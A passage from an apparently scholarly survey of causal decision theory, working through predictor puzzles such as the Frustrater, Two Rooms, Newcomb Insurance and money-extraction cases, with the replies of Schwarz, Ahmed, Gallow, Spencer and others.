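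Neither theory by itself solves the Shell Game. If the only options are the three shells, A is the only ratifiable one, so both theories recommend A, which yields 10 cents. Schwarz suggests that an agent's real options are states of mind, including states of indecision that leave some acts open. Being undecided between B and C, with a 2/3 inclination towards B, would then be an option worth 73.3. It is ratifiable, so the best-equilibrium theory recommends it over A.

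This works only if the predictor can't foresee how the agent's indecision will end. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, describes a case where the predictor can. Someone must choose between three cities. The god Dionysos will subject them to a mildly unpleasant orgy if he has predicted that they will be in Aleppo or Damascus and they go where he expects. If he has predicted Homs, he will release a deadly gas in the other two cities. Another god will torture anyone who goes to Homs. The payoffs are:

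| | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Homs is the only ratifiable city, and being undecided between the other two is unstable. Weirich's rule permits Aleppo or Damascus, since all three cities are unopposed and L is −1 for Aleppo and Damascus but −20 for Homs. Schwarz finds this answer attractive but isn't sure it is right. A person who goes to Homs could defend the choice as two-boxers defend theirs, by saying that Dionysos knew they were rational and left them only terrible options, and that they made the best of what they had.

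Gallow, replying to Schwarz, proposes comparing how much each choice would improve on the alternatives. Someone who goes to Homs expects to be 5 better off than in either other city. Someone who goes to Aleppo expects to be 9 better off than in Homs, so Gallow would avoid Homs here. But if the gas were worth −30 instead of −25, someone who goes to Homs would expect to be 10 better off, and Gallow would go there. Weirich's rule would still recommend Aleppo or Damascus, because L doesn't depend on what the gas would do to someone Dionysos expected in Homs.

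### Whether this brings back evidential reasoning

If the predictor is certain to be right, L and Jeffrey's V give the same numbers, so ranking options by L looks like choosing an act because it would be good news. The best-equilibrium theory looks that way too, since Schwarz says that one equilibrium is better than another because it carries better news about the agent's options. But choosing B in the Nice Demon doesn't cause the demon to have predicted B.

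Weirich replies that news matters only after causal comparisons have determined which options are unopposed, because L ranks only those options. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has the higher L. But two-boxing looks better to someone who has decided on one box, and no path leads back, because one-boxing looks worse to someone who has decided on two. Two-boxing therefore opposes one-boxing, which is excluded before the million can count in its favor. Weirich adds that he changes the past in order to judge a choice together with the disposition behind it, not because he treats acts as evidence.

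Even with this reply, the rule can recommend a causally dominated option. In Spencer and Wells's case of the white and black buttons, pressing with the right hand always pays $5 more than pressing with the left. Someone who has decided to press white with the right hand expects $15 from it, but would expect $90 from pressing black with the left. Someone who has decided to press black with the left hand expects $50, and would expect the same from pressing white with the left. So there is a path from the right hand back to the left, and all four options are unopposed. L is 50 for either left-handed press and 15 for either right-handed one, so the rule recommends the left hand, as Spencer and Wells do. They also recommend two-boxing, so the result need not worry every causal decision theorist.

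Schwarz's own example is harder for Weirich's rule. An agent may open a black box or a white one. If the predictor foresaw black, he put $2 in the black box and $1,000,000 in the white. If he foresaw white, he put $1 in the white box and $1,000 in the black. Neither choice is ratifiable, because deciding on either box makes the other look better. L is 2 for black and 1 for white, so Weirich's rule and evidential decision theory both recommend the black box. Schwarz objects that as the agent reaches for the black box, she knows that the white one holds a million dollars and that her choice has no effect on the contents. He thinks taking the black box is just as irrational as one-boxing, and that she should remain undecided.

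Weirich can answer that the possible million gives her no stable reason to switch. If she decided on the white box, she would be sure that it held only $1 and the black one $1,000. Someone who had looked inside would tell her to open the white box if the predictor had foreseen black, and the black box if he had foreseen white. Since the predictor is always right, she will go against that advice whichever box she opens.

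## Two Rooms: valuing a choice that one will face later

In Two Rooms, an agent decides whether to enter a room in which she must choose against a predictor. Spencer devised the case in *An argument against causal decision theory* because disputes about the Psychopath Button and similar problems rested on opposing intuitions. He argues instead from a general principle about preferences. An agent who knows that she always maximizes U will take $35 rather than enter a room where she could have had $40 for certain.

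### The Frustrater

The room contains the Frustrater, the problem of two boxes and a $40 envelope that Spencer and Wells put to Ahmed. The payoffs are:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Take B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Take the envelope | 40 | 40 | 40 |

In every column, the payoffs of the two boxes add up to 100, so U(A) + U(B) = 100 whatever the agent's credences are. At least one box therefore has a U of 50 or more. The envelope is always worth 40, so it never has the highest U. Deliberating to equilibrium doesn't change this, because at every step some box has a higher U than the envelope. If the predictor is almost certain to be right, V is about 0 for either box and 40 for the envelope.

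### The Guaranteed Principle

In Two Rooms, the agent must enter either Room 1, which pays $35, or Room 2, where she faces the Frustrater. Yesterday the predictor forecast what she would take if she entered Room 2. Her choice of room does not affect that forecast.

Spencer says that a decision guarantees an amount if the agent knows of a particular option that would yield it, and forces an amount if she knows that every option would yield it. Room 2 guarantees $40 and Room 1 forces $35. According to his Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent strictly prefers a decision that guarantees some amount to one that forces a smaller amount. The reason is that extra options can't make a decision worse for someone who will choose rationally. A room containing only the envelope would be better than $35, and adding two boxes that she is free to ignore shouldn't make it worse.

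The argument then runs as follows:

1. If causal decision theory is true, a rational agent knows that she always chooses an option with maximal U.
2. An agent who knows this about herself strictly prefers Room 1 to Room 2.
3. By the Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent strictly prefers Room 2 to Room 1.
4. Causal decision theory is therefore false.

The second premise follows from the two-stage formula that gave the professor's value for accepting a review. The agent is sure that she would take a box in Room 2. If the predictor is almost never wrong, that box is almost certainly empty, so U(Room 2) is about 0. A less reliable predictor makes little difference. Suppose her credences are 0.4 that he predicted A, 0.4 that he predicted B and 0.2 that he predicted the envelope, and that when one box holds the $100 she has a 0.2 chance of picking it. Then

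U(Room 2) = 0.4 · (0.2 · 100) + 0.4 · (0.2 · 100) + 0.2 · 50 = 26.

An unusual form of imaging would change this figure. When the agent supposes that she enters Room 2, she could take her credence in the worlds where she stays out and split it equally between taking A and taking B, ignoring her tendency to pick the empty box. Entering would then be worth 50 in those worlds. With a perfect predictor and a credence e that she will enter, U(Room 2) is 50(1 − e). This equals 35 when e is 0.3, which makes her indifferent between the rooms. Spencer points out that this indifference still violates the Guaranteed Principle, which requires her to prefer Room 2.

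The principle doesn't apply to people who expect to choose badly. Someone with a brain lesion that makes them pick the worst option should pay to avoid a room that contains a very bad option. Spencer therefore doesn't criticize the U-maximizer for preferring Room 1, since $35 is better than an empty box. Her mistake is being disposed to take a box in Room 2, because a rational person would not need protection from her own dispositions.

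A causal decision theorist could reject the third premise by saying that taking a box is rational, and that extra options can hurt a rational agent if a predictor punishes her for how she will use them. But this agent can't say that Room 2 has no good options. If she thinks A and B equally likely to hold the $100, U is 50 for entering and taking either box, 40 for entering and taking the envelope, and 35 for Room 1. She would rank these four courses of action the same way at the door and inside the room.

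Those who accept the argument still need a theory that recommends the envelope, and many of them also want it to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. V gives only the first verdict and U gives only the second. Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, combine the two problems to show that using a weighted average of V and U doesn't work. Their agent can take box A, box B or an envelope that holds at least $40. These options are free, but she can also choose to pay $20 for the envelope. One predictor divides $200 between the boxes as the Frustrater would. Another adds $40 to each box and to the envelope if he predicted that she would pay.

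With perfect predictors, paying for the envelope has a V of 60 and taking it free has a V of 40. Compared with taking it free, paying has a U that is 20 lower, and at least one box has a U that is at least 60 higher. An average that gives V more than half the weight therefore ranks paying above taking the envelope free, and any other average ranks a box above taking it free. Borchert and Spencer argue that taking the envelope free is rational here if the verdicts about the two original problems are both right.

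### How sure she must be of taking the envelope

The second premise concerns an agent who is certain that she will maximize U once she is inside. Suppose instead that she has a credence q that she would take the envelope. If the predictor is never wrong, and her choice of room is no evidence about his forecast, then

U(Room 2) = 40q + 0 · (1 − q) = 40q.

She should enter if q is above 35/40, or 0.875. If taking a box is worth 26, as with the weaker predictor, then U(Room 2) = 40q + 26(1 − q) = 26 + 14q. In that case she should enter if q is above 9/14, or about 0.64.

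Under causal decision theory, taking the envelope would be a lapse. With the perfect predictor, an agent who is 90% sure she will lapse values Room 2 at 36 and should enter, whereas one who trusts herself to maximize U should take the $35. The professor's self-doubt instead gave him a reason to decline an offer that would have been worth accepting if he were reliable.

If an agent is sure that she will take the envelope, her q is 1 and she values Room 2 at 40, so U favours entering. The causal formula gives an objectionable answer at the door only if she also expects to follow it inside.

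### Present acts and future acts

Suppose the agent is already in Room 2 and thinks each box is equally likely to hold the $100. Taking box A then has a U of 50. But at the door, with the same opinion about the boxes, she expected about 0 from entering and then taking A. The values differ because inside the room she uses her present credences about what A contains. At the door, taking A is one of the possible results of entering, so she uses her credences about what A contains given that she takes it. Gerard Rothfus identified this difference in 2022 as the source of the conflict with the Guaranteed Principle.

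Causal decision theorists have openly acknowledged the difference. *Frustration and Delay* quotes Joyce's statement that the theory "assesses future acts using their current news values". It then gives a case that doesn't rely on the Guaranteed Principle or on the assumption that the agent will maximize U later. One of two boxes contains $1,000,000. The agent can take box A now, take box B now, or accept $1,000 and choose between the boxes in five minutes. A brain scan has already shown which box she is likely to end up with, and the million is in the other one. Accepting the $1,000 doesn't affect where the million is or which box she will take, and it isn't evidence about either.

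If she has a 99% chance of ending up with the box that the scan indicated, waiting is worth 1,000 + 0.01 · 1,000,000 = 11,000. But U(A) and U(B) add up to 1,000,000, so at least one of the boxes is worth 500,000 or more if she takes it now. Under causal decision theory, she should therefore refuse the $1,000, although the only effect of accepting it would be to make her $1,000 richer.

This seems to misread the theory. If she prefers box B now, she will still prefer it in five minutes, and could have it with the extra $1,000. *Frustration and Delay* answers that "accept the money and then take B" is not one of her present options. She can only leave the choice to her later self, who will probably pick the empty box. This result is embarrassing for two-boxers, who often say that nobody should turn down $1,000 that makes no difference to whether they get the million.

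Both difficulties disappear if the agent can choose a whole plan by its U, but Spencer denies that she can, because at the door she can choose only a room. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* likewise objects that comparing plans misrepresents the agent's situation by treating her as if she controlled her later acts.

Rothfus proposed a plan-based causal theory that appraises present and future acts in the same way. An agent can appraise them the same way without pretending to choose a plan. For example, she can weight the U of each way she might continue by her credence that she would continue that way. By this method, if she thinks the two boxes are equally likely to hold the $100, Room 2 is worth 40q + 50(1 − q). This is at least 40 for every q, so she enters. In the brain-scan case, if she has no idea which box holds the million, waiting is worth 501,000 and taking a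 box now is worth 500,000.

Rothfus also showed that treating present and future acts alike does not always satisfy the Guaranteed Principle. The principle can fail, for instance, when entering a room is evidence about what is inside. Suppose Room 2 contains a $40 envelope and a box. A predictor who is never wrong put $100 in the box if he foresaw that the agent would enter Room 2, and left it empty if he foresaw that she would enter Room 1. She is 90% sure that she will enter Room 1. If she entered Room 2, she would become certain that the box was full and would take it. Before she chooses a room, however, she values entering Room 2 and taking the box at only 0.1 · $100 = $10. She therefore prefers the $35, although Room 2 guarantees $40.

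### Valuing an act as if it were done

One could also remove the difference by valuing present acts the way causal theorists value future ones. The agent would then judge each act by what she would expect it to have caused, once she had done it. Egan's cases make this method attractive, since Paul would no longer expect a good result from the button if he learned that he had pressed it. But Gibbard and Harper proved in 1978 that the method yields V again.

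The proof, which Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, sets out in a few lines, starts from Stalnaker's conditional. If the agent does A, then the nearest world in which she does A is the actual one. So, given that she does A, "if A were done, S would hold" is true exactly when S is true. Her credence in the conditional, given A, is therefore

Cr(A □→ S | A) = Cr((A □→ S) & A) / Cr(A)

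= Cr(S & A) / Cr(A)

= Cr(S | A).

If we use these credences as the weights in the formula for U, we get Jeffrey's formula for V. Anyone who uses this method to advise Paul against pressing the button must therefore also recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

The collapse concerns only the value of an act on the supposition that the agent does that act. Ratifiability also depends on the value of the other acts on that supposition, which is why two-boxing can still be ratifiable.

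Fusco shows that the collapse also happens with Lewis's conditionals, which are about the chance of S. If the agent does A, then "if A were done, the chance of S would be x" is true exactly when the chance of S is x. Weighting the possible chances by her credences given A therefore gives her best estimate of the chance of S given A. This estimate equals Cr(S | A) as long as her credences follow the chances and she has no information from the future.

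The biased coin from the discussion of K-expectations shows the effect. Conditional on betting, the agent has a credence of only 0.1 that the coin favours heads, so her estimate of the chance of heads is 0.1 · 0.8 + 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.26. The bet is then worth 0.26 · 10 − 0.74 · 6 = −1.84, which is its V, while its U is 2.

Fusco would prefer to block the argument by denying that the agent should adopt Cr(A □→ S | A) after doing A. This learning rule, conditionalization, fails for some sentences. For example, someone who learns that it might rain should have a credence above 0 in rain, but conditionalization cannot raise a credence of 0. Fusco suggests that conditionals about chance follow a different rule, on which an agent who has done A adopts the chances that she previously thought A would produce. This would keep U separate from V, but someone who was 50% sure of the million before taking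 one box would still be only 50% sure afterwards, even with an excellent predictor. Stalnaker's observation that the act should change how the agent bets seems more plausible.

### Risk aversion

The envelope is the only safe option in the Frustrater. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that the envelope's appeal comes from ordinary caution. Lara Buchak's decision theory allows an agent to be cautious about utility itself, not just about money. It values an option at its worst payoff plus each further gain multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much and the function r represents the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility, and if r(p) = p², uncertain gains count for less.

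Suppose an agent with r(p) = p² has a credence of 0.5 that the predictor foresaw the envelope, and 0.25 for each box. Box A then has a 0.75 probability of paying at least 50 and a 0.25 probability of paying 100, so it is worth

50 · 0.75² + 50 · 0.25² = 31.25.

Box B is worth the same. Both are worth less than the envelope, although their ordinary U is 50. Risk aversion has a similar effect in the Psychopath Button case. Suppose Paul loses 1,000 by pressing if he is a psychopath and gains 100 if he isn't, and his credence that he is one is 0.05. Pressing is worth 45 without risk aversion and −7.25 with it.

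A causal decision theorist can therefore take the envelope if they accept this kind of caution as rational, or dismiss its appeal as a familiar mistake if they don't. Solomon admits that the theory doesn't support the envelope for every agent. Someone who is sure enough that the predictor foresaw the envelope will prefer a box. The only argument left for the envelope would then be that people who take boxes usually find them empty, and causal decision theorists already reject that kind of reasoning in Newcomb's problem.

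Solomon extends the reply to Two Rooms. An agent who expects to take the envelope will expect $40 from Room 2 and will enter it. But it isn't obvious that caution explains why Room 1 seems the wrong choice, and those who reject risk aversion can't use this reply. For them, Solomon suggests either Rothfus's theory or treating Two Rooms as another case where causal decision theory handles sequences of choices awkwardly.

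Even a risk-averse agent may be unable to count on taking the envelope. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and divides his errors evenly between the other two options. If the agent with r(p) = p² were sure of taking the envelope, she would have a credence of 0.9 that he had predicted it. A box would then be worth 50 · (0.95² + 0.05²) = 45.25, which is more than the envelope. Solomon calculates that her deliberation settles at a credence of about 0.85 that she will take the envelope. If she forecasts this at the door, she has a credence of about 0.13 that she would end up with an empty box if she entered. Given her attitude to risk, entering is then worth only about 40 · 0.87², or 30, so she should take the $35.

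A much more cautious agent avoids this problem. With r(p) = p⁵, a box is worth only about 38.7 to someone who is sure of taking the $40 envelope, so she can rely on taking it and should enter Room 2. This result depends on the predictor sometimes being wrong. If he is never wrong, an agent who is sure of taking the envelope is also sure that each box contains $50, so she prefers a box however cautious she is.

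## Newcomb's problem followed by a bet: sequences of choices that lose for certain

In Two Rooms, an agent who maximizes U settles for $35 because she knows what she would do in the other room. Arif Ahmed has described sequences of two choices in which each choice she makes has the highest U at the time, yet she knows that another pair of choices would pay more whatever the predictor has forecast. In related cases, she is certain to lose money that she could have kept by doing nothing.

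### Betting on the predictor

Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance, which *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* analyses in detail, begins with a Newcomb choice for small stakes. The transparent box is empty. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise. After choosing, but before seeing what is in the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet on the predictor wins $25 if the forecast was right and loses $75 if it was wrong. A bet against the predictor wins $75 if the forecast was wrong and loses $25 if it was right. The agent is almost certain that the forecast is right. Her total payoffs are:

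| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on the predictor | 125 | −75 |
| One box, bet against | 75 | 75 |
| Both boxes, bet on the predictor | 25 | 25 |
| Both boxes, bet against | 175 | −25 |

Folding back starts with the bet. If r is the agent's credence that the forecast was right, betting on the predictor is worth 25r − 75(1 − r) = 100r − 75, and betting against is worth 75 − 100r. She should bet on the predictor if r is above 0.75, as it is here.

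She can now value the boxes on the assumption that she will bet that way. Let p be her credence that the predictor forecast one-boxing. Then

U(one box) = 125p − 75(1 − p) = 200p − 75

U(both boxes) = 25p + 25(1 − p) = 25.

One-boxing has the higher U if p is above 0.5. An agent therefore has reason to make whichever choice they expect to make.

Either way, she could have had $50 more. If she takes one box and bets on the predictor, then taking both and betting against the predictor would have left her with $175 instead of $125, or −$25 instead of −$75. If she takes both boxes and bets on the predictor, then taking one and betting against the predictor would have left her with $75 instead of $25.

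Ahmed explains in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* that the agent loses because causal decision theory ignores what an act reveals about the forecast while she is choosing that act, but lets her use this evidence in later decisions. Suppose p is 0.5. If she uses U to evaluate her choice of boxes and her bet together, the forecast has only an even chance of matching her choice of boxes. Either pair with a bet against the predictor is then worth 75, and either pair with a bet on him is worth 25. Once she has taken the boxes, she treats her choice as evidence and is almost certain that the forecast matches it, so the bet on the predictor looks better.

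### How much depends on the expected bet

The values of the boxes assumed that the agent was sure how she would bet. Suppose instead that she has a credence q that she will bet on the predictor, whichever boxes she takes. The difference between the two choices is then

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = 100(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If p is 0.9, one-boxing is ahead by 80 when q is 1 and by 40 when q is 0.75. The choices tie when q is 0.5, and two-boxing is ahead by 80 when q is 0. An agent who expects to bet against the predictor is in much the same position as the man in Damascus, because expecting to take one box gives her a reason to take both, and expecting to take both gives her a reason to take one.

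Her choice of boxes therefore depends heavily on how she expects to bet. But if she bets on the predictor, another pair of choices would have paid $50 more, whatever she had expected and whichever boxes she took.

### From a missed gain to a certain loss

An agent who takes both boxes and bets on the predictor still ends up $25 ahead, but she loses money in Psycho Insurance, another of Ahmed's cases. Pressing a button costs $1 if the predictor foresaw it and pays $1 if he did not. The agent can then bet that the forecast was right, which wins $0.50 if it was and loses $1.50 if it was not. If she presses and bets, she loses $0.50 whether or not the predictor foresaw the press.

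Suppose she knows she will take the bet, and let p now be her credence that the predictor foresaw pressing. Pressing has a U of −0.50, and not pressing has a U of 0.50 − 2p, so pressing is better if p is above 0.5. Someone who expects to press can therefore press, bet and lose 50 cents, although she would have lost nothing by doing neither.

Schwarz replies in *A dutch book against CDT?* that the best-equilibrium theory avoids this loss. Pressing and not pressing are both ratifiable, but someone who decides not to press expects to gain $0.50, so the best-equilibrium theory requires not pressing. The permissive theory seems to allow pressing.

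Schwarz doubts even this, because it isn't clear how the agent would bet after an act that she doesn't expect to perform. Someone sure of pressing is also sure that the predictor foresaw it. When she imagines not pressing, she might imagine still trusting the predictor, or she might imagine knowing that he has made a mistake. Let s be her credence that she would still take the bet if she didn't press. Not pressing is then worth −1.50s, so pressing is better only if s is above 1/3. Schwarz compares her to a two-boxer who imagines taking only the opaque box, and thinks it defensible to say that the two-boxer would knowingly be taking an empty box.

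The same doubt affects Newcomb Insurance. An agent who is sure of taking one box expects $125. If she would bet against the predictor after taking both boxes, taking both would get her $175, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. Two-boxing isn't ratifiable either, because an agent who is sure of taking both boxes expects $25 but would get $75 by taking one box and then betting against the predictor.

### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

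*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) describes a case in which only one choice is needed to produce an expected loss. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she expected the buyer not to buy. Both think her forecast is right with probability 0.75. A buyer who takes a box therefore loses 25 cents on average, since 0.25 · 3 − 1 = −0.25.

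Buying one of the boxes nevertheless has a higher U than refusing. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's credences that the seller foresaw no purchase, the purchase of box 1, and the purchase of box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Buying that box has a U of at least 0.5 · 3 − 1 = 0.50, while refusing has a U of 0. The reasoning is the same as in the Frustrater, but here the buyer will probably lose money.

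Oesterheld and Conitzer make the loss certain by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her forecast on Sunday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A buyer who knows that he will maximize U on Tuesday expects to lose $0.25 in that sale, so he pays. He loses $0.20 for certain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

This result also depends on what the buyer expects to do on Tuesday. If his credence that he will buy a box then is q, going ahead is worth −0.25q, so he should pay the $0.20 only if q is above 0.8. An evidentialist, who uses V on Monday, would also pay if he expected to maximize U on Tuesday.

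The seller can profit even if she is right only 55% of the time, by putting $2.10 in a box instead of $3. At least one box then has a U of $0.05 or more to the buyer, but she pays out only 0.45 · 2.10 = $0.945 on average for each dollar she takes. A completely unpredictable buyer would avoid this expected loss, but Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a deterministic computer program cannot be unpredictable to a seller who knows its code.

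A buyer with a coin could toss it to choose a box, gaining $0.50 on average if the seller could not foresee the result. But the seller could retaliate by watching for coin tosses and emptying the boxes when she sees one. Requiring the choice to be ratifiable doesn't help either, because none of the three options is. Even someone who has decided to buy nothing thinks that both boxes are probably full, and so would prefer to buy one.

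Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that causal decision theorists could give up the assumption that the buyer has a single credence for each state. He might instead have several sets of credences, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is, and judge each option by its lowest expected utility across the sets. Both boxes then look like bad purchases, so he keeps his money. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher on every set of credences.

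Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that a good causal theory recommends buying a box. If an option must have the highest U at the moment of choice, the buyer should remain undecided. As long as the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, the buyer can expect a profit and shouldn't pay to avoid the sale. If the seller can foresee it, the buyer has no stable attitude. Schwarz thinks that refusing is still intuitively better than buying in that case, but he also has some sympathy for the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any option there. On that view, a buyer who expects to buy a box should still pay the 20 cents to avoid the sale.

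### Paying to exchange a box

Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes a loss that doesn't depend on how confident the agent is of any choice. Boxes A, B and C form a cycle, with A following C. The predictor guessed which box the agent would end up with. He left that box empty, put $100 in the next one, and put a bill for $100 in the remaining one. He is right 80% of the time, and his errors are split equally between the other two boxes.

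Suppose the agent asks an assistant to fetch box A. The assistant offers to fetch B instead for $60, and says that C is no longer available. If the agent's credence that she will keep A is a, her credences that the predictor foresaw A, B and C are 0.1 + 0.7a, 0.8 − 0.7a and 0.1. Then

U(keep A) = 100 · 0.1 − 100 · (0.8 − 0.7a) = 70a − 70

U(switch to B) = 100 · (0.1 + 0.7a) − 100 · 0.1 − 60 = 70a − 60.

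Switching is better by 10 for every value of a. If she had asked for B or C, she would have the same reason to pay for the next box. On average she breaks even on the contents and loses the $60, although she could have asked for B at the start and kept that box.

Gallow, who thinks U gives the right advice about switching, says causalists can't blame this on being offered less money, because someone who never pays to switch would do better with the same boxes. Schwarz thinks the set-up does favour such people. If the predictor expects someone to pick A and keep it, A is empty and B holds $100. If he expects someone to pick A and switch, A holds the bill and B is empty. People who switch therefore start with a worse box, which explains why they are glad to switch but doesn't account for the fee. However the predictor filled the boxes, anyone who switches to B pays $60 more for it than someone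 who picked B at the start.

### Whether the agent could have chosen the better sequence

Two-boxers often argue that nobody should choose an act if they know some identifiable alternative would leave them better off. Ahmed holds that whatever supports this principle also supports the corresponding principle for sequences of choices. Since maximizing U violates the second principle in Newcomb Insurance, he concludes that causalists have no good reason to rely on the first.

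*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* answers that the principle for single acts requires people to make the most of their present situation, in which a sequence of choices is not an option. Two prisoners who betray each other would both have done better if both had kept silent, but neither could have brought that about alone. The agent is in a similar position with respect to her later bet. In Newcomb Insurance, the better pair of choices always differs from the actual pair in both the boxes and the bet, so she can't reach it by changing only one.

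The reply has the odd consequence that the timing of the bet matters. If the agent chose the boxes and the bet at the same moment, all four pairs would be options, and no pair with a bet on the predictor would be ratifiable. But if she bets a minute later, having learned nothing except what she did, she should bet on him. A causalist who thinks expected utility ranks only acts under direct control can accept this, because the delay takes the bet out of the agent's present control. Someone who thinks a rational person should be able to rely on herself for a minute will see it as the original objection again.

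Gallow compares the exchange case to a tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding another animal. An agent who can't bind herself is like a series of separate people, each choosing rationally, who together bring about a bad result. Schwarz objects that herders who cared only about the total good of the community would not ruin the pasture. The agent cares about the same total payoff when she picks a box as when she pays to exchange it, so the comparison doesn't explain her loss. She treats different things as fixed in the two choices, which is closer to Ahmed's diagnosis than to Gallow's.

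### Binding later choices

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne proposed another defence in 2004. In their best-known example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to Eve, and offers them to her one at a time. If she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself in advance, she would accept some large finite number and stay in Eden. They conclude that she loses because she cannot bind herself, not because decision theory is at fault.

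Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls the assumption behind this defence the Binding Principle: counterintuitive results don't count against a decision theory if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He rejects it because an agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem. The ability to bind oneself is useful, but so is omniscience, and nobody excuses a theory's bad advice on the grounds that an omniscient agent would not have needed it. He objects in the same way to telling the man in Damascus to toss a coin he doesn't have.

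Meacham accepts a weaker excuse. If no decision rule could avoid a bad result without the agent binding herself, then the result is no objection to any particular rule. But some rules do avoid these results. One, which he calls committal decision theory, ranks strategies covering every decision the agent might face, using her initial credences and utilities. She then follows the best strategy at each point, even if she never committed herself to it. The rule has a drawback. It would tell an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar to go there, even if she expects to drink once she arrives, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

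Binding would only partly protect the buyer of boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that if he ranks whole plans by U on Monday, he won't pay the $0.20, because planning to refuse both offers leaves him 20 cents better off whatever the seller predicted. But the seller has already made her prediction, so a plan to buy one of the boxes still has a U of at least $0.50. He therefore avoids the certain loss but still buys a box at an expected loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer also ask how the rule should apply if his wife, who shares his bank account and his beliefs, makes Monday's choice for him.

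### When a plan and its steps agree

Schwarz asks when an agent who maximizes U can carry out the plans she would choose. He assumes that her basic desires stay the same and that she receives no relevant news between choices. A plan is choosable if she could rationally pick it from a list of all the possible plans. It is implementable if, at each choice point, she could rationally do what it says. In Schwarz's discussion, the permissive and best-equilibrium theories fare differently:

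| Principle | Permissive theory | Best-equilibrium theory |
|---|---|---|
| A choosable plan is implementable | Holds if she can foresee her later choices | Fails |
| The rest of a choosable plan stays choosable once she has begun it | Holds | Fails |
| If a plan has the highest U, so does each act in it when its time comes | Fails | Fails |

The principle in the bottom row fails because a plan can have the highest U only while the agent expects not to follow it. For someone who is sure she will take one box in Newcomb Insurance, taking both boxes and betting against the predictor has the highest U, 175. If she then took both, she would no longer think he had predicted one-boxing, so she would no longer want to bet against him.

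#### The coin variant

To show that a choosable plan may not be implementable, Schwarz adds a third way of choosing the boxes in Newcomb Insurance. The agent can toss a fair coin to decide between one box and two. The predictor always foresees whether she will toss, but not how the coin will land. This adds two plans, with these average payoffs:

| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
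| Toss, bet on the predictor | 75 | −25 |
| Toss, bet against | 125 | 25 |

The only choosable plan is to toss the coin and bet against the predictor. Once she has settled on it, the forecasts are equally likely, so the plan is worth $75, and no other plan is worth more. But if she chooses step by step, she can decide on one box while expecting to bet on the predictor, for an expected $125. The best-equilibrium theory requires her to do this, so she can't rationally carry out the only plan she could have chosen. The permissive theory also allows her to toss the coin and then bet against the predictor.

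The agent does better here without the power to choose a plan. If she had it, she couldn't rationally settle on one box, and the opaque box would be full only half the time. This is awkward for the view that bad sequences result from an inability to bind oneself, since binding would cost her $50 on average. Schwarz's explanation is that having more control is evidence that the box is less likely to be full. For any given contents, the plan with the coin does at least as well as one-boxing and betting on the predictor. It pays $125 on average if the box is full, as one-boxing does, and $25 instead of −$75 if the box is empty.

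#### Two Buttons

The best-equilibrium theory also fails the principle in the middle row. In Two Buttons, an agent who has pressed one button can press a second. The theory forbids her to do so, even though pressing both was the only plan that was ratifiable at the start. Pressing only the first button was not ratifiable then, because if the predictor had foreseen that plan, she would have got $12 by following it and $15 by pressing neither. Once she has pressed the first button, she can no longer press neither, so stopping there becomes ratifiable.

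Schwarz proves that the permissive theory always passes this test. If a plan is at least as good as every other plan for someone who has settled on it, it is at least as good as those that begin the same way. Carrying out the first part gives her no evidence that she hadn't already taken into account when she settled on the plan, so the rest of it remains at least as good as any other way of continuing.

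#### Where the proof needs certainty

Proving that each single act in such a plan has the highest U is harder, because the agent must compare it with other acts, and she may not be able to foresee what would follow them. Schwarz assumes that she is always certain what she would choose later if she made a given choice now. He also assumes that if she is certain of doing one act and then another, she is certain that the first would lead to the second. He admits that the first assumption is not plausible in general, because an agent facing two equally good options may not know which she would pick, and he calls the second debatable.

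The proof depends on this certainty, as an example with a friendly predictor shows. Suppose an agent can take $60 or enter a room with two boxes, where the predictor has put $100 in the box he expects her to pick. He is right 90% of the time, and she thinks he is equally likely to have predicted left or right. The plans "enter and take the left box" and "enter and take the right box" are each worth $50, so taking the $60 is the best plan. But if she doesn't know which box she would pick, entering is worth 0.9 · $100 = $90, because she will probably pick the full one. Taking the $60 is then choosable as a plan but irrational as a first step, even under the permissive theory.

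In a comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow suggests that his exchange case is a further counterexample. Every plan with an exchange is $60 worse than some plan without one, so only plans without an exchange seem permissible at the start. Yet once the agent has picked a box, U requires her to exchange it. Schwarz answers that none of these plans is choosable, because settling on any box makes another look better, so his principles don't apply to them. He accepts that the case seems to violate a broader principle, which also covers plans that an undecided agent may end up carrying out.

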